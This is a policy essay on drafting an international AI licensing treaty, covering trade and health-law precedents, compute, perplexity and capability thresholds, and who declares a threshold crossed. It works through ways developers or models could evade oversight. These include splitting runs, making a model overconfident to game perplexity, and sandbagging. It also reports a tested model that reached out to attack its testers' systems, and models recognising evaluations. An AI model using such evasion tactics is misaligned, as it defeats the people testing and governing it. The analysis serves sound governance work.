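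The United States complained anyway. India's Patents Act of 1970 excluded patents on medicines themselves and required officials to refuse applications for anything it excluded. An administrative instruction could not override that statute, so a rival manufacturer could have asked an Indian court to throw out a mailbox application, or waited ten years and challenged the patent. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's *India* reproduces the first WTO panel's reasoning that the mailbox would be useless without legally sound filing dates.

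India appealed, arguing that a state's account of its own law should stand unless there was compelling evidence against it. In the WTO's *India* (1997), the Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, examined the Patents Act for itself. It held that India had to give the applications a sound legal basis, and it was not persuaded that the instructions would survive a challenge in court. *WTO's Engagement with National Law* (Pratap, 2021) identifies the objection as "legal insecurity". The problem was therefore that the instructions conflicted with a statute, and a country whose instructions contradicted no law might do better under the same test. But instructions to officials would still not give them the power to make an AI company apply for a licence.

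The duty in the marketing rights dispute resembles a capability-threshold trigger even more closely, because India owed nothing to any particular applicant until a series of future events had occurred. India argued that it therefore needed no law until then. It pointed out that other articles of the agreement expressly required members to empower their officials in advance, and argued that the drafters would have included a similar requirement here if they had wanted one. It also warned that many WTO duties depend on a future date or event, and that nobody could sensibly read all of them as requiring immediate legislation. These are about the best arguments available for the after-the-fact reading of the AI licensing sentence.

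The United States replied that a state cannot grant a right that its law does not provide. Under India's approach, the first company to qualify would have to apply for a right that did not exist and wait for Parliament to legislate, and India would be in breach at least until then. One American company had already met the conditions abroad but could not find out how to apply. The European Communities added that applicants needed to know which office to approach and how their rights compared with their competitors', and that a law passed later could not meet that need.

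The Appellate Body ruled that India should have had the legislation in force since 1 January 1995. It required a law years before most applicants could have used it, even though the treaty did not expressly require one. This makes the ruling the best available authority for arguing that an AI treaty can require national law to be in place from day one.

The ruling is still narrower than it first appears. The Appellate Body rejected the panel's broad appeal to members' "legitimate expectations" and warned against reading words into a treaty that are not there. It relied instead on the link between the two articles, which were plainly meant to work together during the waiting period, and on India's admission that it needed legislation to grant the rights. Even the United States accepted that members did not have to enact every future WTO duty at once. A licensing duty on its own has no companion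 clause of this kind. The ruling should make a lawyer somewhat more confident in the day-one reading, but a drafter could make better use of it by pairing the licensing duty with a duty to accept applications from the first day.

India complied quickly by treaty standards. When WTO members adopted the ruling in January 1998, the United States said that India had been in breach too long to justify significant further delay, according to WTO minutes. The two governments agreed on a fifteen-month deadline. India's parliament had failed to pass the required amendment to the Patents Act for four years, but it did so in March 1999, within the deadline, once trade sanctions were possible.

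### Health capacities that governments graded themselves

The International Health Regulations (2005), which bind nearly every country, set a deadline for much more than passing a law. Each state had to develop "core capacities" to detect, report and respond to outbreaks, including laboratories, trained staff, controls at ports and the necessary legislation. It had two years to assess its existing capacities and five years from the regulations' entry into force to finish. For most countries, the deadline was 15 June 2012. A state could get two more years by showing a need and submitting a plan. In exceptional circumstances, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) could grant up to another two.

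By the 2012 deadline, 42 states, or about a fifth, said they had the required capacities. In November 2014, after the first extension had run out, the figure was 64, about a third. Another 81 had asked for the second extension, which was meant for exceptional circumstances, and 48 had not told WHO what they intended to do. Since the last extensions ended in 2016, WHO has tracked progress mainly through graded scores, which do not give a comparable share of states that met the final deadline.

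All of these figures came from governments' own answers. After Ebola overwhelmed Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, WHO introduced voluntary evaluations in which foreign experts visit a country and score it together with national officials. The visits made the scores more credible, but in 2021 an independent panel set up at the request of WHO's members found that countries' preparedness scores had not predicted how well they coped with COVID-19. The Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers compile, had ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, and both then had high death rates. The panel thought the scores had left out political leadership and public trust.

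A 2023 study by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues qualifies that finding. After adjusting for the age of populations and for unreported deaths, it found that countries with better scores did have fewer excess deaths. The capacities were probably worth having, but a government that had them could still fail to use them, and no questionnaire about laboratories would have revealed this in advance. An AI treaty that asked governments to score their own readiness would have the same weakness, and it would be worse where officials had never handled a real case.

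States tightened the regulations through amendments adopted in 2024, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments require each state to name a national authority to coordinate the work, adjusting its laws where appropriate. The original text had required only a contact point for communicating with WHO. The amendments also create a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding.

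### Import and export licences for ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. By the mid-1990s smugglers were selling banned refrigerants, often by passing off new chemicals as recycled ones, and many governments had no way of knowing what crossed their borders. The parties responded in 1997 by adding Article 4B, which required each party to "establish and implement" a licensing system for imports and exports by 1 January 2000, or within three months of the article's entry into force for that party, whichever was later. Developing countries could wait until 2002 for one group of chemicals and until 2005 for another.

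The three-month rule in effect required states to do most of the work before they ratified. A state that ratified in 2008, for example, could not realistically draft a law, train customs officers and start issuing licences in three months. The rule also requires states to "implement" the system, so a state with an unused statute has not complied. Within three months of introducing its system, a state must report on it to the protocol's secretariat, which circulates a list of the parties that have done so. By the mid-2010s nearly every party was on the list. When the parties added another family of chemicals in 2016, they used the same formula with new dates.

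This is the best record of the four treaties, but the task was also the easiest. Customs officers already inspected goods at the border, and a licensing system gave them one more document to check. To license the training of AI models, a government would have to find the activity first and then judge a technical risk.

Border licences also do not reveal domestic production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas whose production should have ended by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. China already had a licensing system, but the factories making the gas had no reason to apply for a licence.

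### What moved governments to act

Deadlines were useful but weak on their own. The International Health Regulations set a clear deadline. Most states missed it, but everyone could see that they had. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention set no date, so the OPCW's members took six years to agree that the remaining states were late. They then set a deadline, which most of those states also missed.

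Model laws and drafting assistance help less than their popularity suggests. The OPCW's lawyers could improve a bill, and many governments had nobody else to ask, but the lawyers could not get parliaments to schedule it. Their work did little within the two years that members had allowed. It may have helped later, since the share of members with full legislation has roughly doubled since 2005, although the criteria have changed.

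Money seems to have mattered more, particularly when it paid for staff. The Montreal Protocol's fund helps finance permanent ozone offices in well over a hundred developing countries, so each has an official whose job includes keeping the licensing system running. The fund also made some later grants conditional on an enforceable system of licences and quotas. The chemical weapons treaty offered training and visits but no comparable support for salaries, which fits GAO's finding about ineffective authorities. The two treaties differ in so many other ways that nobody can say how much of the gap is due to money.

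Trade pressure can get states to pass national laws, but only if it targets the failure to pass them. The chemical weapons and ozone treaties both restrict trade with countries outside them, which gives a state a reason to join but no reason to pass a law once it has joined. India, by contrast, faced possible sanctions for not having the required law.

Outside review was most effective in the Indian case as well, because the reviewers asked whether the system would hold up in court. In a questionnaire, India could have truthfully reported a working mailbox with nearly two thousand applications. The OPCW still relies on self-reporting, and in 2025 some governments described less complete laws than they had reported in earlier years. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping. Some states told it that they had no full overview of their own chemical weapons legislation.

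Some problems appear only when a law is put into practice, even if the law is sound and the office enforcing it is funded. When the American rules came out, the Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted. During the first eighteen months, American officials and inspectors disagreed several times about which parts of a plant the inspectors could enter. By February 2006 the department had hosted 67 inspections and made 81 visits to help companies prepare, and the disagreements had ended. An inspection cost a company about $24,000 on average, less than half what the Bureau of Industry and Security had expected in 1999. An AI regulator would have less time to learn on the job, so it would need to practise on smaller training runs first.

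## Defining the threshold

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention work from lists of named chemicals, and a laboratory can confirm whether a sample contains one. AI has no comparable substance to list. The licensing sentence covers "any model exceeding the capability threshold in Annex A", and negotiators still have to decide what the annex measures. They have four main options:

| Threshold | What it measures | When a state can know | How to check it | How a developer could game it |
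|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic done during training | Before the run, from the developer's plan | Chip records, power use, training code | Split the run, or get more from less computation |
| Capability tests | What a model can do under set conditions | Once at least part of the model exists | Independent testers repeat the test | Give testers a weakened model, or train it to score low |
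| Harm or incidents | Damage or near misses | Afterwards | Investigation | Hide the incident or blame something else |
| Combinations | Usually compute first, then tests | In stages | Different checks at each stage | Stay below the first stage |

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines its threshold by compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance.

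### The figures in the draft treaties

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has three compute thresholds:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a state must report a training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training on large amounts of data. Any new training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
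- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans all training, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body may grant for uses such as medicine.

A parallel version on the website If Anyone Builds It keeps these numbers but treats 30 days' silence from the treaty body as approval, unless the body gives notice that it needs more time. An understaffed treaty body could therefore approve training runs without reading the applications.

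These thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A low threshold suits their aim of halting progress towards superintelligence, but it could not work as a trigger for some later date, because developers crossed it before anyone could sign the treaty.

Miotti sets the upper threshold at the same 10^24 FLOP and the lower one at 10^21. Between the two, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Above the upper threshold, states would prohibit possessing and using a model as well as developing it, whereas the MIRI draft leaves existing models in use. Miotti also prohibits "human-level" AI, defined as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, regardless of compute. Miotti's draft has no test for this, so two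 governments could disagree about whether the same model was already illegal.

The drafts count different operations. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. A company could argue that a low-precision training run contains hardly any FLOP as the treaty defines them. The MIRI draft closes this gap by counting the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

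The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes set the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. Audits of models above the threshold would include tests at intervals during development by public bodies with access to the model's inner workings. The treaty uses compute only as a first filter, which is sound because compute can support little more than that. Its weakness is that development pauses only if the risk is "unacceptable", a word that a developer's lawyers would contest. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could ask for proof that risks stay below quantified levels, as nuclear regulators do, but nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk reliably for an AI model.

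Other proposals would start regulating at higher levels. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^23 FLOP from Tolga Bilge, 10^24 from Robert Trager and others, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI. Bilge would also ban development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What sixteen chips can do

A compute threshold is useful only if inspectors can find the computers. The MIRI draft therefore requires states to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

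The draft rates one H100 at 989 TFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second. The arithmetic for an undeclared cluster at the limit is short:

- 16 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second
- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years

Chips rarely run at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster needs 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues also calculate times of 7.3 days and two years, assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's full speed, and chips running at 50 per cent of that speed. They conclude that someone could use undeclared chips to evade the monitoring threshold but would find it impractical to reach the threshold at which training is banned.

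The ban on post-training is easier to evade. The same cluster reaches the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days at full use, or six months at 40 per cent. A small group could download a powerful model and exceed the limit within a year without owning a cluster it would have to declare. The draft's definitions also don't state that successive runs on one model add up, so a developer could argue that many runs just under 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

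A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent use would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A regulator who waited for the running total to cross the threshold would probably act too late, so the duty has to attach to the planned total.

The draft bans work towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, and a developer would deny aiming for it. Under Article II, therefore, unauthorised AI development that violates the limits on training compute "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so inspectors need to prove only the unauthorised computation, not the developer's intent.

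This assumption makes enforcement much easier, but the consequences could be severe. According to MIRI, states could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted military action. The draft doesn't say whether a developer may rebut the assumption. It is also unclear whether "limits" includes the reporting threshold, which a university could cross in about a week through a clerical mistake. A drafter who borrows the idea should let the developer offer evidence of another purpose and apply the assumption only above the thresholds for prohibited training.

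### Why computation drifts from capability

Algorithms are the main reason capable models can fall below a compute threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed they used more. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone would miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

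The disclosure worries some supporters of compute limits. A forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes post-training and called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. The disclosure shows that a treaty written in 2024 with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would already have missed models it was meant to cover. But even 10^25 FLOP is ten times the threshold for MIRI's ban, the strictest draft, so the disclosure doesn't show that frontier models can escape that draft.

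Post-training widens the gap between the computation used in a model's initial training and what the model can do. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This can add a lot of ability relative to the computation it uses, and a treaty that counts only the initial training does not account for this gain.

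Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs. A trained model that works through a problem in many steps, or tries several solutions and keeps the best, can succeed where it would fail with a quick answer. The training total excludes this computation, and Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count it. Counting it would be awkward because the total would then depend on what customers do after release.

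### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI recently proposed another measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and perplexity measures how well those probabilities match what actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the text that followed. If it assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, its perplexity over them is 4, the same as if it had given four words equal probability each time. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the average inside the brackets instead and call it the loss.

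On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for developers to agree on shared measures of progress. Eight days later OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity and other evaluations, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

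Perplexity has advantages over compute. It improves when the algorithms used in initial training improve, so it captures gains that a FLOP count misses. As Lorica (2026) pointed out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has also remained useful while many tests became obsolete. And developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after initial training, which would help a regulator who has to act early.

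The strongest reply came on 4 December from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but objected that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the comparison behind this objection. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of about 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

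Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the index scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, so outsiders can't fully check the comparison. But the loss figures are OpenAI's own, and the same pattern is visible without the index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If a treaty had relied on perplexity alone, its parties would have seen almost no progress in that period.

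Comparing loss across companies is harder still, because models divide text into different pieces and each laboratory measures loss on its own data. OpenAI's values come from internal code that outsiders can't verify, as InfoCom noted. A treaty body could solve part of this by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character.

Cheating would remain fairly easy, because perplexity depends on confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the measure doesn't always favour the more accurate model. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right nine times in ten, but always with 99.9 per cent confidence. Its perplexity is about 2.0, the same as tossing a coin. A model that is right only eight times in ten, with 80 per cent confidence, gets about 1.6 and appears stronger, since lower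 perplexity is better. A developer could therefore make a capable model look weak by making it overconfident, without changing its answers.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on initial training could push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which can train models to optimize for scores. He would combine a capability index measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies. This approach is better for a treaty, though much harder to draft. Perplexity could still be used as an additional trigger for early testing.

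### How far to trust a capability test

Some error in test scores is due to chance. A model that can solve half of all problems of a certain kind will score 55 or more on a test of 100 such problems nearly one time in five. If the treaty sets the threshold at 55, two honest laboratories testing the same model could easily disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

Other errors depend on the tester's skill. Small changes to the wording of a question can shift a model's score considerably, and so can better tools or more time. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a test that does it poorly can underestimate what the model can do. Developers know their own models best, but Scholefield and colleagues note that developers have a conflict of interest when a high score would restrict their product.

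Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an untrained person make a weapon. Righetti suggested tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help.

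Models can also cheat on capability tests. The UK's AI Security Institute built an automated monitor to detect cheating, and treats the results as a lower bound because the monitor may miss cases. In one test of hacking ability, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The model failed the test, but a treaty body that received only the score would have learned nothing about its hacking ability and would have missed the most worrying behaviour. Testers should therefore submit their logs as well and prove that each task has a solution.

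A model might also score low on purpose. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the AISI found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously. That summary dates from January, so it is weak reassurance about December's models.

It is harder to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold when the model can recognise a test. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, an apparent improvement. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported Kaplan's caution that models' growing awareness of evaluations makes such results harder to interpret. Those scores concern behaviour, and nobody has shown that the same awareness lowers scores on tests of ability. Still, a treaty that attaches a costly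 licence to a high score gives developers a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities. Testers who can train the model further are partly protected against missing an ability, because a little training on the task may bring it out.

A high score from a well-run test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it. An annex should therefore treat the two results differently.

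### Incidents and combinations

A threshold based on harm avoids most of these technical arguments, and a parliament would understand it immediately. But the duty would begin only after the harm had occurred, too late to prevent an epidemic or the release of dangerous weights. Governments may also argue for months about whether AI caused the damage.

Incidents are more useful as a backup to the other measures. McCandlish's example suggests that a model below the compute threshold can still be involved in a serious incident. Drafters then have to specify in the annex whether near misses count. The AISI's runaway test caused no harm, so a threshold based on harm would miss it, even though a treaty should cover that kind of warning.

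Combining measures is therefore sensible, but the result depends heavily on whether the treaty joins them with "and" or "or". An annex covering models with a loss below 0.89 *and* a capability score above 145 would, on Kaplan's figures, cover neither GPT-4.5, whose score is too low, nor o3, whose loss is too high. With *or*, it would cover both. "And" may be a reasonable concession when negotiators fear burdening harmless models, but it lets a developer avoid coverage by keeping a model outside whichever threshold is easier to control.

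### A sample definition and annex entry

The following text uses a capability test as the trigger. It uses compute to decide which models need testing and, once the trigger is met, which planned training runs need a licence. The numbers are illustrative.

> **Definition.** A model exceeds the capability threshold if:
>
> (a) it has reached the capability in Annex A;
>
> (b) its developer plans to train it from a model that has reached that capability; or
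>
> (c) any model has reached that capability, and the planned training would bring the total computation used on the new model, and on every model from which it derives, above 10^25 FLOP.

> **Annex A, entry 1 (practical help with dangerous biology).** (1) A model has this capability if the share of untrained people who complete the laboratory tasks in Protocol 1, which use harmless materials, is at least 20 percentage points higher among people using the model than among people with only internet search. (2) Each Party shall require testing of every model above 10^25 FLOP before release, and of any model that a serious incident or near miss gives reason to suspect. (3) Two public institutes, neither from the developer's country, shall each run the trial. The developer shall give them the model without its safety refusals, provide the best available tools, and allow them to train the model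 further. (4) Each trial shall include at least 100 people in each group, and each institute shall report a 95 per cent confidence interval. The model has reached the capability unless the whole interval lies below 20 points. (5) If the institutes disagree, a third institute shall repeat the trial within 60 days, and the result that two institutes reach shall prevail. Until then, the Parties shall treat the model as having reached the capability. (6) A trial cannot establish that a model lacks the capability if the tasks were faulty or if the logs show that the model cheated or held back.

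Paragraph 4 is deliberately strict. If 15 per cent of people manage the tasks with internet search alone, a model passes a trial with 100 people in each group only if the measured improvement is about 9 percentage points or less. With 400 in each group, the limit rises to about 14 points. A developer that believes its model is harmless therefore has a reason to pay for a larger trial. Under the opposite rule, a model would cross the threshold only if the whole interval lay above 20 points, so a small, sloppy trial would favour the developer.

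Testers may be hard to find, since few countries have an institute that could run such a trial. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose discussions the AISI reported in February 2026, might supply some testers or draft the protocol. The trial would also take months, which is tolerable before a release but far too slow for a decision about a training run already under way. Part (c) of the definition therefore relies on the planned computation, although a sufficiently efficient new model could fall below that threshold and go unnoticed until someone tests it or something goes wrong.

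## Naming who declares the threshold crossed and when duties begin

The laboratory trial in Annex A ends with reports from two institutes. Drafters still have to decide who turns those reports into a determination, and on what date the licensing duty then begins. The sample clause gives the task to a "Council", which could mean anything from a panel of engineers to a meeting of ambassadors. There are five main options:

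| Who decides | Who can block it | Rough time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, by its own report | The developer | Days | Missed crossings, because the report restricts its own product |
| The state that hosts the developer | That government | Weeks | Late findings that protect a national company |
| A technical body | Anyone who controls access to the model or holds a veto | Weeks with existing results, months with a new trial | Measurement errors in either direction |
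| A vote of the parties | A large enough minority | Months, unless they hold a special meeting | Votes that follow trade interests or alliances |
| Nobody: the duty starts once a measurable fact exists | Nobody | None | Crossings that nobody notices |

A developer usually knows first what its model can do, so a treaty needs the developer's report even if someone else decides whether the threshold has been crossed. But developers may sometimes have a reason to exaggerate. Because one determination starts the licensing duty in every member country, a developer with a large compliance department could report its own model as dangerous so that smaller rivals would have to pay for licences they can less easily afford.

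Automatic effect suits a compute threshold, which a developer can check before training, but not a capability threshold, because a state could breach its duty before any test had shown that the duty had begun. It is probably best to have duties begin automatically when a compute threshold is crossed, to have a technical body declare when a capability threshold is crossed, and to let the parties vote only to overturn that body's decisions.

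### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The closest working precedent is Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, under which one official, WHO's Director-General, determines for nearly every country whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". Hemmat and colleagues (2025) list the three criteria: the event is extraordinary, it puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease, and it may require a coordinated international response.

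Officials in the country with the outbreak first have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, and another 24 to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency. The Director-General then consults the government. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), if they agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of experts which measures to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency, and the Director-General decides. The government can argue its case but cannot veto the decision. If it refuses WHO's help in assessing the outbreak, WHO should tell other governments what it knows when the risk is large enough. The recommendations that follow a declaration are only advice, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General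 extends them.

Even without a veto, the system was slow in January 2020. The committee met on 22 and 23 January, when China had confirmed 557 cases of the new coronavirus and 17 deaths. WHO (2020) recorded that members disagreed, with several thinking it too early for a declaration "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee suggested an intermediate level of alert, and the Director-General did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly fourteen times as many, and the virus had reached 18 other countries, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020). This time the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and the Director-General declared an emergency.

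The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the delay was about eight days. The panel thought WHO could also have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people unless evidence showed otherwise, which is in effect a default rule. But those eight days probably did less harm than the weeks that followed. Most governments took no forceful action until March, and the panel called February "a lost month". Waiting had seemed less costly, and the declaration did not oblige governments to follow WHO's advice. A finding that an AI threshold has been crossed should therefore start specific legal duties, although experts will hesitate longer over a finding that has expensive consequences.

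The committee had asked for a level of alert below the emergency. In 2024 states added one above it, the "pandemic emergency". It covers a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
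- it requires rapid, coordinated international action involving whole governments and societies

PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, presented the new level as a way to trigger more effective cooperation. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in global health law, objected in Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* that by the time it was declared it would be "almost too late to do anything about it", and preferred graded alerts that begin earlier. His objection is slightly too strong, because the words "at high risk" allow a declaration before the disease has spread widely, but he is right that a lower level is missing. An AI treaty could have a preparation threshold to start testing and other preparations, and a higher action threshold to start the main restrictions. Experts who were still unsure could then declare the lower one crossed.

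The Director-General has since shown how quickly one official can act. On 17 May 2026 he declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The affected Congolese province had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and Uganda had two confirmed cases, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). He had not yet convened the Emergency Committee, dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reported. Article 12 allows him to declare an emergency first if the affected governments agree. The committee was still meeting in November, when WHO (2026) updated its recommendations. A technical body for AI would need the same freedom to act on partial evidence, a duty to review its decision later, and a published method. In the resolution that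 adopted the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, member states asked for a risk assessment approach to guide future declarations.

### What two AI drafts do when members disagree

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom an Executive Council appoints for four years and can dismiss. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It takes decisions by consensus, and each member can veto those of the technical body. The compute limits apply automatically, so nobody has to declare them crossed, but other decisions need judgement. What happens when one of the two governments objects depends on the decision:

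| Decision | Result if the United States or China objects |
|---|---|
| Approving a monitored training run | The run does not start |
| Pausing a run because of worrying behaviour | The veto cancels the pause |
| Changing a threshold in an emergency | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | No inspection takes place |
| Finding that a state broke the agreement | The Council makes no finding, but states may act alone |

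Under the first two results, either government can stop a run from starting by having its inspector withhold a signature, but either can also cancel a pause ordered because tests during the run revealed something alarming. The government that hosts the developer has the most reason to cancel such a pause. Drafters could fix this by keeping a pause in force until both governments agree to lift it.

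The emergency power over thresholds is closer to a good interim measure, but a change made under it should not lapse because a government withholds approval. Suppose better algorithms lead the Director-General to lower the limit above which training is banned from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on 1 March. A government whose company wants to exceed the new limit can withhold its approval, and the old limit returns on 31 March.

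Scher and colleagues modelled their short-notice inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Their AI draft instead requires consensus to proceed, so a suspected government with a seat on the draft treaty's Council can block the inspection.

A deadlock over a violation is the most dangerous case. Any party with credible evidence may still act alone and, as a last resort, use force. The Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so a member that ordered a strike could block a finding against itself. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Scher and colleagues hope these short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they set no deadline for the ruling.

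The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues has no voting rule, and two of its sentences lead to opposite results when AI safety institutes disagree. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so one doubtful institute might be enough to hold up development. But states should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, and a divided network has arguably not determined that, so development would continue.

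The institutes may not have equal evidence either. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. The host country's institute could then block a declaration by finding nothing alarming. China also had no single official institute when they wrote in 2025, though five Chinese bodies together performed similar functions, so negotiators would have to decide which of them takes part. Letting any two institutes from outside the host country require a 90-day pause would solve much of this, provided the host country gives them access to the model.

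### Writing the clock

The following article could accompany the licensing clause and Annex A. The numbers are illustrative.

> **Determinations.**
>
> (1) *Notice.* Each Party shall require developers to report within 24 hours any sign that a model may have reached a capability in Annex A. The Party shall notify the Technical Body within 72 hours of learning of the sign, and the Technical Body shall inform all Parties at once.
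>
> (2) *Interim measures.* From the notice until the Technical Body decides, the Party shall prevent the model's release, the transfer of its weights and its further training, except for tests under Annex A.
>
> (3) *Deadline.* The Technical Body shall decide by majority within 120 days of the notice or, if Annex A requires a third trial, within seven days of its result. No Party has a veto.
>
> (4) *Default.* If the Technical Body or a third institute misses its deadline, the interim measures shall continue, and the developer may apply for a provisional licence under the conditions in Annex B.
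>
> (5) *Effect.* A determination that a model has reached the capability starts the licensing duty immediately for the Party with jurisdiction over the model, and 30 days later for every other Party. Until a determination, a disagreement between institutes affects only the model they tested.
>
> (6) *Reversal and appeal.* The Parties may reverse a determination by a three-quarters vote. Within 14 days, the developer or any Party may appeal to three independent experts because of faulty procedure or new evidence. The experts shall decide within 30 days, and the determination shall remain in force meanwhile.

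States need national law for the interim measures before they need it for anything else in the treaty. If a state's licensing statute takes effect only on a determination, it gives officials no power to freeze the model in the months before, so the freeze needs its own legal basis. A freeze also does little good if the developer has already published the weights, so the duty to report begins at the first sign of the capability.

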